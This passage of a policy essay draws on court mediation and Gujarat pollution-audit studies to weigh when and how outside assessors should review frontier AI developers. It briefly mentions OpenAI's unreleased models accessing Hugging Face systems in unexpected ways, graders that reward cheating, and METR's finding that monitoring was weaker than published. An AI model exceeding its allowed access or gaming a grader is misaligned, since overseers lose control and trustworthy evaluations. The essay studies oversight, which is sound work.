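The differences between the RAND programs are slight evidence against the premise. Sessions took place a year or more after filing in the one mediation program whose cases closed marginally faster. Two programs with sessions in the first six months saved no time, and in one of them only 21% of mediated cases settled. RAND's two early neutral evaluation programs also differed in timing. Most sessions took place four to five months after filing in one, while the average was a year in the other. Wissler reports no difference in time or cost for the program with later sessions, although lawyers filed fewer motions and slightly fewer cases went to trial.

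### Trials of early sessions

The best evidence for going early comes from a federal court in western Missouri, which randomly assigned some lawsuits to compulsory mediation and others to none. The two sides had to meet the program's administrator within 30 days of the defendant's response to the complaint. According to Lande, the mediation cases closed after an average of 7.0 months, compared with 9.7 months for the others. Of the cases that had a mediation session, 38% settled there and another 37% settled within the next three months.

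The overlap problem does not affect this saving of almost three months, because cases were assigned to early sessions at random. But one highly respected court employee mediated nearly all the cases, free of charge and with strong support from local judges and lawyers. Other courts might struggle to find as good a mediator.

A third group in Missouri could choose whether to mediate. Those who did had their sessions two to three months later than the compulsory group, and their cases took 9.2 months on average. That is much closer to the 9.7 months for cases without mediation, so the delay may have removed most of the benefit. Another possible explanation is that people with harder cases were more likely to choose mediation.

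Only 11% of the lawyers in Missouri said the sessions came too soon, while 63% said they did not. Wissler notes that complaints that mediation came too early were more than twice as common in another court, where it usually took place after discovery was complete. Lawyers seem to judge the timing by what they are used to, so their objections are weak evidence that a session is too early.

California tested early mediation on a larger scale, in five courts. State officials reported in 2004 that the program reduced the trial rate by 24% to 30% in San Diego and Los Angeles, which had good comparison groups. They estimated that this could save 521 trial days a year in San Diego and 670 in Los Angeles. Cases often had their first conference with the court three to five months after filing, and the deadline for mediation was often two to three months after that, so "early" mediation could happen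 eight months after filing. The percentages are also relative, so in a court where 3% of cases go to trial, a 30% reduction would avoid a trial in fewer than one case in a hundred.

In California, failed mediation made cases take longer. Wissler describes a similar result from a 1992 evaluation by Craig McEwen, in which mediated cases that didn't settle took about two months longer than cases outside the program. This may have been because the court suspended discovery until mediation ended. Early mediation can save time, but it can also delay a case if it fails.

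Early court involvement can also create work. Lande cites another RAND study in which lawyers worked more hours when judges managed cases early, unless the judges also shortened the time allowed for discovery. If two sides would have settled in month five anyway, making them prepare a detailed plan in month two wastes money.

An Arizona court rule required lawyers to discuss mediation and similar options early in a case and report back to the court. The rule did not increase early discussion or settlement. Many lawyers ignored it and the courts did not enforce it, so the result shows little about what early discussion could achieve.

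More recent figures come from Hennepin County, Minnesota, where a family court offers neutral evaluation to separating couples about a month after filing. According to a local judge, 74% of the couples it referred in 2008 settled at least part of their dispute, generally within a month. But only about two-thirds of couples chose evaluation, and they may have been the ones most willing to compromise. Lande gives no comparison with the couples who declined.

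The Missouri and California programs are good evidence that early mediation can achieve more than no mediation. They are much weaker evidence that early mediation achieves more than late mediation, because neither court randomly assigned similar cases to one or the other.

### When the evaluator speaks

Rosenberg and Folberg's 1994 study of early neutral evaluation is the only one of the four evaluation studies in Wissler's review that assigned cases at random. Most sessions took place four to five months after filing. The evaluators, experienced lawyers who worked without pay, assessed the strengths and weaknesses of both sides in 80% of cases, and in 45% they also predicted how a trial would end.

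The satisfaction of litigants and lawyers was not related to how early the session took place, but it was related to the order of events within the session. They were less satisfied when the evaluator gave an opinion before settlement talks had begun than when the evaluator gave it during the talks or after they had stalled. They may have wanted the evaluator to hear them out first, or found the opinion more useful once they knew exactly where they disagreed.

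A litigant could be satisfied with the session and still ignore the evaluator's advice. But this is one of the few findings about how people receive a neutral person's view at different times, and it suggests that the view can come too soon.

### Mediation on the day of trial and after it

People in mediation can still reach an agreement minutes before a judge would decide for them. Small claims courts, which handle disputes over modest sums, mostly hold mediation on the day of the trial. Most studies in Wissler's review found that between 47% and 78% of these cases settled, compared with 27% to 63% in general civil courts. The higher rates don't show that waiting helps, because small claims disputes are simpler and few of the people involved have lawyers.

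Mediation of appeals is a harder test of the premise because a court has already ruled, often after a trial, and both sides have spent far more than at the start of the lawsuit. The review includes six studies that compared appeals sent to mediation with appeals that were not, and five of the studies used something close to random assignment. In most comparisons, the appeals sent to mediation were 10% to 20% more likely to end before the lawyers filed their written arguments or appeared before the judges.

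The success of these programs suggests that people still listen to neutral outsiders after spending money on a dispute. One explanation is that the ruling gave both sides new information about the strength of their cases. Another is that an appeal begins a new round of spending. Most of the programs held their first session within two months of the appeal, typically before the lawyers had written their arguments, so the two sides could still avoid a large expense. How soon the next large expense is due may matter more than how long the dispute has lasted.

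### Whether commitment is the cause

None of the court results described here separates escalation of commitment from ordinary reasons to continue a case. Wissler mainly measured timing in Ohio by the number of months since filing, which reflects past spending, remaining costs and each side's expectations together.

The results on discovery indirectly test whether past spending makes people stubborn. If it did, cases where more discovery had been done should have settled less often, and they did not. But discovery also gives the two sides a more similar picture of the evidence, which should make settlement easier, so the two effects could have cancelled out.

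Lande summarises several reasons that Wissler and Bob Dauber gave for thinking an early conference might help. Because the court would require both sides to attend, neither would look weak by coming. A fixed date would overcome the difficulty of getting everyone together. An early meeting might also stop the conflict from escalating as each side grew angrier in response to the other. This differs from escalation of commitment, in which people cling to a bad investment, and either can happen without the other.

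The Ohio results give little support to the idea about anger either. Mediators rated how contentious the two sides' relationship was at the start of the session, and the ratings were unrelated to settlement. Most of these people were strangers who had been in a car accident, so hostility might matter more between business partners or former spouses.

People may even be less open to a neutral person at the beginning of a case. Sally Engle Merry and Susan Silbey interviewed residents of a New England town and found that by the time a conflict was serious enough to take to an outsider, people wanted vindication or an ally rather than a compromise. They might become more receptive after a few months of legal bills. Their lawyers may have less reason to hurry, since those paid by the hour lose income when a case ends early.

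In a direct test, researchers would randomly assign similar lawsuits to a session in, say, month two or month ten, and count every settlement up to a fixed date, including those reached before the later session. At each session date, they would also ask both sides what they had spent, what they still expected to spend and how likely they thought they were to win. If the later group settled less often even after accounting for remaining costs and expectations, escalation would be a plausible explanation.

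## Mandatory and voluntary participation

The federal court in western Missouri that had good results from early mediation ordered people to attend. Outside assessors of AI mostly work by invitation. The argument's fourth premise is that people also act more readily on early advice under those terms. Testing it requires some care about the word "mandatory", because a rule can impose four separate duties on a developer:

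- **To attend.** The developer has to meet the assessor and hear the findings.
- **To give access.** It has to let the assessor test models, read records or question staff.
- **To respond.** It has to state what it will do about each finding and why, but it can reject any of them.
- **To obey.** It has to make the changes that the assessor, or a government acting on the findings, demands.

Any of these can exist without the others. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic withdrew two models because of an order it had to obey, although American law had not required it to let outsiders test them before release.

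Court orders to mediate impose little more than a duty to attend. In most of the general civil programs that Wissler reviewed, lawyers had to come with their clients or someone else who had authority to settle. A defendant could sit through the session, reject every suggestion and carry on towards trial. Wissler reports that mediators in Ohio told the judge whether a case had settled but not what anyone had said. One Ohio court also made lawyers submit a short memo on their position, which is a very mild duty to give access.

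This research can therefore show whether people change their decisions after they have to listen to a neutral person, but not what happens when they must open their records to an assessor or carry out the assessor's recommendations.

### Ordered and chosen sessions

Wissler's review includes two studies of small claims courts that compared cases ordered into mediation with cases whose parties chose it. Neither found a difference in how often cases settled, which is evidence against the idea that being forced to attend makes people stubborn. People who had been ordered to attend were also no less likely to keep to the agreement afterwards. Neither study assigned cases at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

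The results from general civil courts are more mixed:

| Program | Cases compared | Settlement in mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, pilot courts | Picked by a judge or requested by a party, against picked at random | About 14 points higher for the picked or requested cases (r = .144) |
| Ohio, Settlement Week courts | Nominated by both sides, by one side or by a judge | No difference (r = .004) |
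| McEwen's 1992 evaluation | Voluntary, against randomly assigned | 42% against 34% |
| Western Missouri | Voluntary, against randomly assigned | 48% against 33% |
| Two other studies | Voluntary, against mandatory | No difference |

Many people in the more successful group in the Ohio pilot had not chosen to be there, so the result is not a finding about consent. If one side asked for mediation, the court ordered the other side to come too, usually without revealing who had asked. Judges also referred cases that neither side had put forward.

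What those cases had in common was that somebody thought mediation might help. The judges considered such things as whether the two sides had a continuing relationship and how much money mediation could save them. In the Settlement Week courts, people had picked all the cases, and it made no difference whether both sides, one side or the judge had done the picking. Taken together, the two results suggest that choosing a promising case matters more than having everyone's agreement. (Wissler's later review counts Ohio among the studies that found no difference, which fits the Settlement Week courts but not the pilot courts.)

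### Why volunteers look better

A voluntary mediation program can have a higher settlement rate than a mandatory one and still settle fewer cases. Suppose that half of 100 lawsuits involve people who are willing to compromise, and that mediators can settle 60% of those cases but only 30% of the rest. If a court orders everyone to attend, mediators settle 45 cases, a rate of 45%. If it only invites them and just the 50 willing cases go to mediation, mediators settle 30, a rate of 60%. The higher rate is a selection effect, because the mediators are equally good under both programs.

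With AI, selection could make voluntary assessment look more or less effective than it is, and a list of published reviews is not enough to tell which. A developer that invites assessors may be unusually willing to act on what they find, which would make voluntary assessment look more effective. But if it invites them mainly when it expects a good result, as Charnock and colleagues warn, the assessors will find little to change and voluntary assessment will look less effective.

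### The shuffled cards in Missouri

Western Missouri is the most useful case because the court tried both mandatory and voluntary participation on the same pool of lawsuits. Stienstra, who studied the program for the research arm of the federal courts, describes the method in *Demonstrating the Possibilities of Providing Mediation Early and by Court Staff*. Whenever someone filed an eligible case, a clerk took the next card from a shuffled pack and assigned the case to group A, B or C. Parties in group A had to take part, those in group B could volunteer, and those in group C could not take part. The judges had disagreed about whether the program would achieve anything, and the sceptics accepted it on condition that it was a real experiment.

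By August 1996 the clerks had dealt 1,011 A cards (compulsory) and 1,017 B cards (voluntary). The program's administrator had held first meetings in 845 of these cases. About two-thirds were in the compulsory group, which makes roughly 560 meetings there and 280 in the voluntary group. Many of the other compulsory cases had ended before a meeting could take place. The voluntary group had only half as many meetings even though its members received a written invitation with strong encouragement to accept, and sometimes a telephone call, and the mediator was free and much admired.

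Combining these figures with the settlement rates of 48% for the voluntary group and 33% for the compulsory group gives about 135 and 185 settlements at the meetings, respectively. The estimate is rough because the counts and percentages may not cover exactly the same cases, but it shows how making meetings compulsory can lead to more settlements in total despite a much lower success rate.

The compulsory cases also closed sooner. Stienstra estimates that they saved 2.2 months compared with cases that could not take part. Lande estimates a somewhat larger saving for the compulsory cases, but only about two weeks for the volunteers.

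One likely reason is that the volunteers' sessions came later. In a compulsory case, the administrator set a date as soon as the defendant began to engage with the lawsuit. In a voluntary case, he had to invite both sides and wait for them to accept. Voluntary cases may therefore have both more willing participants and later sessions, and simply comparing volunteers with everyone else cannot separate the effects of the two.

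The comparison is also a little unfair to the volunteers. Some lawsuits collapse within weeks, before anyone could accept an invitation, and those cases lower the average only for the group that could not take part. A fairer test would compare everyone who received a B card with everyone who received a C card, whether or not they went on to mediate.

This is a problem for the fourth premise. The Missouri program is among the strongest evidence that early intervention works, but the benefit appeared mostly among people who were required to participate.

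### How people took being ordered to attend

The order to attend does not seem to have caused much resentment. Among lawyers who attended a meeting in Missouri, 9% thought the administrator put too much pressure on people to settle and 66% disagreed. About three-quarters said the meeting had encouraged the two sides to be more realistic, and 96% wanted the program to continue. Approval is weak evidence that mediation saves time or money, but it is relevant to whether people mind being made to attend. The answers cover both compulsory and voluntary meetings, though about two-thirds of the meetings were compulsory.

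The court required clients to attend with their lawyers, though the program's designers had argued over whether it should. When clients were present, 70% of the lawyers said the clients' presence had helped to resolve the case, and only 1% said it had got in the way. One lawyer wrote that clients sometimes refuse to hear bad news from their own lawyer, and that an outsider "can certainly get the client's attention".

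Judges in West Virginia took a similar view of their own mediation program. The Federal Judicial Center's *Report to the Judicial Conference Committee on Court Administration and Case Management* (1997) reports their view that required attendance helped make the program work, along with well-trained mediators and an informal, nonbinding process. This is only the judges' opinion, and 44% of the lawyers who took part said the sessions had contributed nothing to a settlement. The appeals programs that Wissler reviewed are stronger evidence. All but one could send cases to mediation without both sides' agreement, so their success came largely from people who had not jointly chosen to mediate.

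An order to attend needs someone to enforce it. In Missouri, anyone who wanted to leave the compulsory group had to persuade the administrator or file a motion with the judge, and exceptions were rare. Arizona's rule on early discussion had no such enforcement.

### California and England

California's early mediation pilots included both kinds of court. Judges in Fresno, Los Angeles and San Diego could order people to mediate, while in Contra Costa and Sonoma both sides had to agree. Anderson and Pi (2004), in *Evaluation of the Early Mediation Pilot Programs*, compared how long cases took with and without the program. These are the results for the larger cases:

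| Court | Type | In the program | Comparison cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego | Mandatory | 310 days | 329 days |
| Los Angeles | Mandatory | 241 days | 264 days |
| Fresno | Mandatory | 348 days | 398 days |
| Contra Costa and Sonoma | Voluntary | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The savings in the mandatory courts range from 6% to 13%, far less than in Missouri. Unlike in Missouri, late timing does not obviously explain the gap between mandatory and voluntary courts. The first conference with a judge came about four to five months after filing in both voluntary courts, about the same as in San Diego. This is slight evidence that the power to order mediation itself saves time.

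Other explanations are possible, however. The mandatory courts paid for the first three or four hours of mediation. Contra Costa offered two free hours, and people in Sonoma paid the market rate from the start. The voluntary courts also compared cases from before and after the program began, which is a weaker method than the random assignment in Fresno and parts of Los Angeles.

Contra Costa, a court with voluntary mediation, did best on cost. Lawyers there estimated costs 60% lower and working hours 43% lower in the cases they compared, while none of the other four courts had a significant difference. Anderson and Pi partly compared people who had agreed to mediate with people who had not, so the Contra Costa result may reflect who volunteered. People who choose mediation may also prepare for it properly and waste less effort.

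England adopted the duty to attend on a large scale in May 2024, when its county courts began automatically sending most small money claims to free telephone mediation. A judge can penalise someone who misses the appointment, but not someone who attends and refuses to settle.

### What AI developers have to do

In December 2026, the main rules and commitments on outside assessment of frontier AI are these:

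| Rule | Is it binding? | Duty towards outsiders | Stage it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Mostly not | Whatever the company promises | Whichever the company names |
| EU code of practice | For developers that sign it | Access for outside evaluators, with exceptions | Mainly just before release |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, with audits required from 2028 | Access for an auditor every year, and a published summary | No particular stage |
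| US pre-release access framework | No | Access for the government | Up to 30 days before release |
| White House Accord | No | Hiring an outside auditor, whose reports go to a board committee | No particular stage |

None of these clearly requires a developer to let outsiders examine a model during training, and none requires the developer to obey the assessor. A developer that wants an assessment during training has to arrange it, much like the volunteers in Missouri.

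**Company frameworks** are the policies in which developers describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the field is new, and a company may do more in practice than its framework promises.

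The wording is a more serious problem than the scores. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate", and often did not make clear who could veto a decision. An outsider cannot show that a company broke a promise to consider a step. Some companies had also weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification.

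California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers internal deployment, and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. Because developers can be fined for breaking their own commitments, they have a reason to keep those commitments vague.

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose the most serious risks, and signing the code of practice is one way to show compliance. Signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. They are also expected to bring in independent evaluators before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. This expectation comes closest to a real duty to give evaluators access, and the code makes it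 more concrete by setting a standard of 20 business days for testing. But it applies mainly just before release.

Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the requirement covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For any covered developer, $3 million is less than 0.6% of the previous year's revenue. The law may still matter beyond Illinois, since lawmakers cited in Dougherty (2026) estimate that Illinois, California and New York account for about 40% of the American AI market.

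Lawyers' descriptions of the audit differ slightly. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it an audit of the developer's compliance, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes auditors examining the risks of models and the measures against them. The difference could be large in practice, because a company with a vague framework will pass easily if auditors mainly check whether it followed that framework.

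The date of an annual audit also doesn't depend on when a model is ready. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available in July 2026 and released GPT-6 Astra in September. If its annual audit had taken place in June, both models would have been on the market for months before the next one. An audit might still happen to take place while a model is being trained.

**The US access framework.** An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the arrangement amounts to licensing in practice. A developer that has seen the government force a competitor to withdraw its models may not feel free to refuse. That pressure could get reluctant developers to participate as effectively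 as a law would, but it applies shortly before release and leaves them less certain about what they have to do.

**The White House Accord.** In September 2026, President Trump signed an agreement with the heads of five companies and OpenAI's president. AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) reports that the agreement is fewer than 400 words long. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The Accord states that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

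On 3 December the White House added dates for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each is to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the January date. The board review is the closest any of these arrangements comes to a duty to respond, but it does not oblige the company to publish an answer. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor who starts on 31 December would have only a month before the committee is due to meet, and might have nothing to report by then.

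The Accord could still cover models in development. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement, which calls for controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". OpenAI's unreleased models accessed systems at Hugging Face in this way. An auditor who took the wording seriously would have to examine how a company runs its models internally, long before launch. Whether companies will allow that depends on the contracts they sign with their auditors.

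### The case for invitation

Voluntary arrangements can start quickly. The six companies agreed to have auditors in place within about three months of signing the Accord. Illinois will require its first audits about a year and a half after its law was signed, partly to give developers time to prepare. That is a long wait in a field where a model can be out of date within months. But a hurried audit may be poor, and the companies have promised only to hire auditors by their deadline.

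An invited assessor may also see more than one whose access is required by law. METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to test the company's monitoring from the inside, and the investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. A law requiring this kind of help would be hard to write, because legislators would have to list in advance which records, graders and staff an assessor could ask for. A resentful developer could then hand over only what was listed. During training, the most important information may be something nobody thought to list, such as an engineer's doubts about a repair.

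Supporters of voluntary assessment can claim a third advantage, which is candour. Engineers may speak more freely to an assessor their company invited than to one who could report them to a regulator, and company lawyers may tell staff to write less down once an audit becomes compulsory. This worry is reasonable, but the courts have partly addressed it. Ohio required people to attend talks but kept what they said secret from the judge. A law on AI could likewise require access but protect what staff say. The public would then learn less, which matters more for a dangerous model than for a dispute over a car accident.

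### The case for compulsion

Voluntary assessment misses the developers that decline it. Anthropic broke no American law when it refused to let the AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and the institute could only accept the refusal. In Missouri, inviting people to meet produced half as many meetings as ordering them to, and those who stayed away were probably the least inclined to settle. If the AI developers that decline are the ones with the most to hide, a voluntary system will miss more than half of the problems even if it covers half of the models.

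Voluntary participation also lets developers choose when to be assessed. Suppose a company saves ten checkpoints during post-training, and its own tests find worrying behaviour in three of them. If it invites outsiders to examine one of the other seven, the outsiders can do honest work and still publish a misleadingly reassuring result. This can happen without dishonesty by the company, since its staff could sincerely regard the three as unfinished. A requirement that fixes the timing of assessment removes that choice, provided the developer cannot control when the assessed checkpoint is saved.

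Developers may become less willing to volunteer for assessment as they spend more on training. A developer that would have to repeat $25 million of training if an assessor found a serious fault has a good financial reason to avoid assessment. It would have had much less to lose by agreeing before the run began. A voluntary system may therefore lose developers at the stage when they are also least willing to act on bad news.

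Mandatory participation has its own weakness, because a developer can take part without paying attention to the assessment. It could send junior staff to meet the assessor, supply the records and file the report. The Missouri court dealt with this by making clients attend in person. An equivalent rule for AI would require the executive who can stop the training run to hear the findings, and perhaps to answer them in writing. The executive could still continue the run, just as a litigant can refuse a settlement.

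Some benefits of both approaches are available without a new law. Before training starts, a developer could sign a contract that lets an assessor examine several randomly chosen checkpoints and requires an executive to respond within a few days. Participation would be voluntary, but the developer would commit before it knew which checkpoints would look bad. The contract would not bind developers that refused to sign, and an assessor hoping for more work might hesitate to enforce it.

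## Neutrality of the assessor

An honest, careful assessor can still hesitate to annoy a developer it hopes to work with again. This matters for the fifth premise, that people also act on early advice when it comes from the kind of assessor available. The mediators in Ohio were court employees or unpaid volunteers, and neither side had hired them. AI assessors usually work on terms the developer has accepted and can decline to renew.

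### Four kinds of neutrality

People call an assessor neutral for at least four reasons. The assessor might have no stake in the result, or might not depend on the company under assessment for money, access or a future job. The assessor might also behave impartially, for example by hearing everyone out and holding every company to the same standard. Or the people affected might simply regard the assessor as fair.

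An assessor paid a flat fee has no financial stake in any one result but still depends on the developer, which can hire someone else next time. Researchers at a rival company don't need the developer's goodwill, but their employer gains if the developer has to delay a launch. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early discussions with Hugging Face. Hugging Face distributes models that compete with Anthropic's, so it could be independent of Anthropic and still have a stake in the result.

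An assessor can keep a good reputation after losing the other kinds of neutrality. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. The firm ignored signs of fraud at Enron.

METR may instead be too close to the AI companies. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check, partly because METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR would fail that standard.

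Yet METR has been blunt about Anthropic's work. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) replied that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but later evidence, including METR's own tests, persuaded it that the risk was very low.

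The review shows that a neutral assessor can give firm opinions, even two that favour different sides. It doesn't fully answer Gyges, because social ties could influence which questions an assessor thinks to ask, and a sharply worded review of the wrong questions would still look independent.

### How mediators behaved in court

Ohio's mediators differed in how much they shared their own opinions. Wissler reports that they helped people evaluate their own cases in 89% of sessions, by asking questions or testing how realistic those people's hopes were. In the pilot courts, mediators assessed the merits themselves in 31% of sessions. Across all nine courts, they recommended a particular settlement in 28% of sessions and kept their views to themselves in 40%.

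| What the mediator did | Link with settlement | How the parties felt |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed the merits of the case | r = .087, or about 9 points | The process was fairer |
| Recommended a particular settlement | r = .204, or about 20 points | They were under more pressure, and the process was less fair |

In these figures, telling people what to do was associated with more settlements than telling them how strong their case was, but it was also perceived as somewhat less fair. But the mediator may not have caused all of the extra settlements. A single mediator handled nearly every case in four of the five pilot courts, so the comparison within each of those courts is mostly between sessions run by the same person. A mediator might well propose a settlement figure only after seeing that the two sides were close.

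If the pattern does carry over to AI, an assessor has to choose between influencing the developer's decision now and keeping its goodwill for later. A recommendation, such as "go back to the day-20 checkpoint", may be more likely to produce a decision than an assessment of the merits, such as "this grader rewards cheating". An assessor who arrives just before release can risk some resentment more easily than one who needs the developer's cooperation for another four months.

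Mediators' experience in mediating was associated with more settlements, but their expertise in the subject of the dispute was not. This is a poor reason to send generalists into an AI company, because nearly all the mediators were lawyers, they already knew the subject in about 70% of cases, and more than half the cases concerned car accidents. Someone who has never worked with reinforcement learning is unlikely to notice a faulty grader, even if they are a skilled mediator.

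Wissler found that 89% of the parties and 97% of the lawyers called the mediator neutral, although only 55% of the parties were satisfied with the experience. People whose cases settled generally rated the mediator higher, so perceived neutrality was partly a reaction to the result. For the same reason, a developer's praise for an assessor who approved its model is weak evidence that the assessor is neutral.

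Some courts used an evaluator who already had power over the case. In the federal early neutral evaluation program in San Diego, one of the two that RAND studied, the evaluator was a magistrate judge who also supervised the lawsuit before trial. A magistrate judge doesn't depend on either side and has no stake in who wins. But a lawyer might be reluctant to admit a weakness to someone who will later rule on disputes over evidence. The lawyer might also take the judge's opinion more seriously because of the judge's power over the case. RAND's results don't show which effect matters more.

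The court studies barely vary the mediators' independence. The Ohio pilot courts paid their mediators a salary, and the Settlement Week courts used unpaid volunteers. Neither study compared a mediator chosen by the court with one chosen and paid by the defendant. The research can suggest how an independent person should behave, but not what happens when independence is missing.

### Auditing factories in Gujarat

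An experiment on industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat varied the independence of auditors. The state required certain factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the regulator, and the factories chose and paid these auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 factories over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

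About half the factories, picked at random, were randomly assigned an auditor instead of choosing their own as before. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee. Engineers repeated the measurements at some factories soon after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings proved accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. At least 52% of factories had therefore passed when they should have failed. The reported readings clustered just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were choosing numbers to please their clients.

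Under the new terms, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that was really over the limit. Auditors who worked under both arrangements in the same period reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests the problem was mostly the terms of the work rather than a shortage of honest people.

The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants. The companies made different decisions because someone was going to report truthfully on them, and this kind of change matters for AI.

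The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeat visits. The reports also went to a regulator that could punish or close a factory. If the same honest reports had gone only to the factory's managers, pollution might not have fallen. The auditors were measuring something with a unit and a legal limit, but ambiguous evidence about a model's motives has many defensible interpretations. An AI assessor who wants to please a developer can therefore choose a favorable interpretation without inventing a number.

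The Gujarat study showed very clearly that the source of an assessor's work affects what the assessor reports, and it is much better evidence on this question than the court studies. It doesn't show whether to assess early or late, since the factories were already running.

### Who controls an AI assessment

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to estimate how far AI was speeding up the company's research. The arrangement differed from both the courts and Gujarat:

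| Decision | Ohio mediation | Gujarat experiment | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the neutral | The court | A random draw | Anthropic |
| Paying | The court, or nobody | A central fund | METR's own funders, with free use of AI models from Anthropic |
| Granting access | The court, by ordering people to attend | State rules | Anthropic |
| Setting the timing | The court | State rules | Anthropic and METR, by agreement |
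| Controlling the report | The mediator, who told the judge only whether the case had settled | The auditor, who reported to the regulator | METR, but Anthropic could remove non-public information |

METR does well on financial independence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no money from Anthropic and used its free access to models mostly for analysing data. METR's *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so METR could presumably pay for its own computing if it had to.

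However an assessor is funded, it can enter a developer's offices only with the developer's permission. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report* that its need for good relations with the companies affected how it designed the pilot. Gyges similarly complains that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. This dependence is likely to be worse for assessment during training, because an assessor who follows a training run needs permission to continue for months, while a reviewer of a finished model needs a checkpoint for only a couple of weeks. A developer annoyed by a report partway through the run could end the arrangement.

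Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer and assessor agree on access rights in advance. The developer would then have to give a specific reason for refusing any request. They also list unannounced assessments, at a time the assessor chooses, as one option. These would have some of the advantage of Gujarat's repeat visits, because the developer could not prepare only for a scheduled date.

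Without a law, it is harder to take the choice of assessor away from developers. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms for every engagement, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, in either direction. Many contributors to their paper work for organisations that assess AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit if companies bought more audits. Their advice on independence is more credible than this interest suggests, because those organisations would lose some business and staff under strict rules on payment and hiring.

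An assessor may control the test but not what the public learns from it. In an experiment, the auditing organisation AVERI tested Google's Gemini with questions that Google could not see, while Google kept the model hidden from AVERI. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, then gave Google a confidential report. AVERI published no safety score. The test was more independent because Google could not have trained Gemini on the questions, but outsiders cannot tell whether the results were alarming or whether Google acted on them.

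Anthropic has since given up some control over publication. It announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. In the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 春夏冬 (2026) writes that the team has six people and that Anthropic has no veto over publication of their analysis. Anthropic also said in its announcement that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is the difficult requirement for evaluators who use Anthropic's offices, hardware and models.

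### Evidence that readers cannot see

METR's October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report was done on the older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

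Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models pursuing aims that people did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

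The public version of Anthropic's report left out some examples that led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of that version alone would therefore have judged the monitoring too favourably. METR was able to warn readers about this without revealing the examples. If Anthropic had removed the warning too, METR's judgement would have been just as independent but of no use to outsiders.

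Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a critical review that it could have blocked. But one case doesn't show what a company would do with a much more damaging review, and readers would never learn of a review it vetoed.

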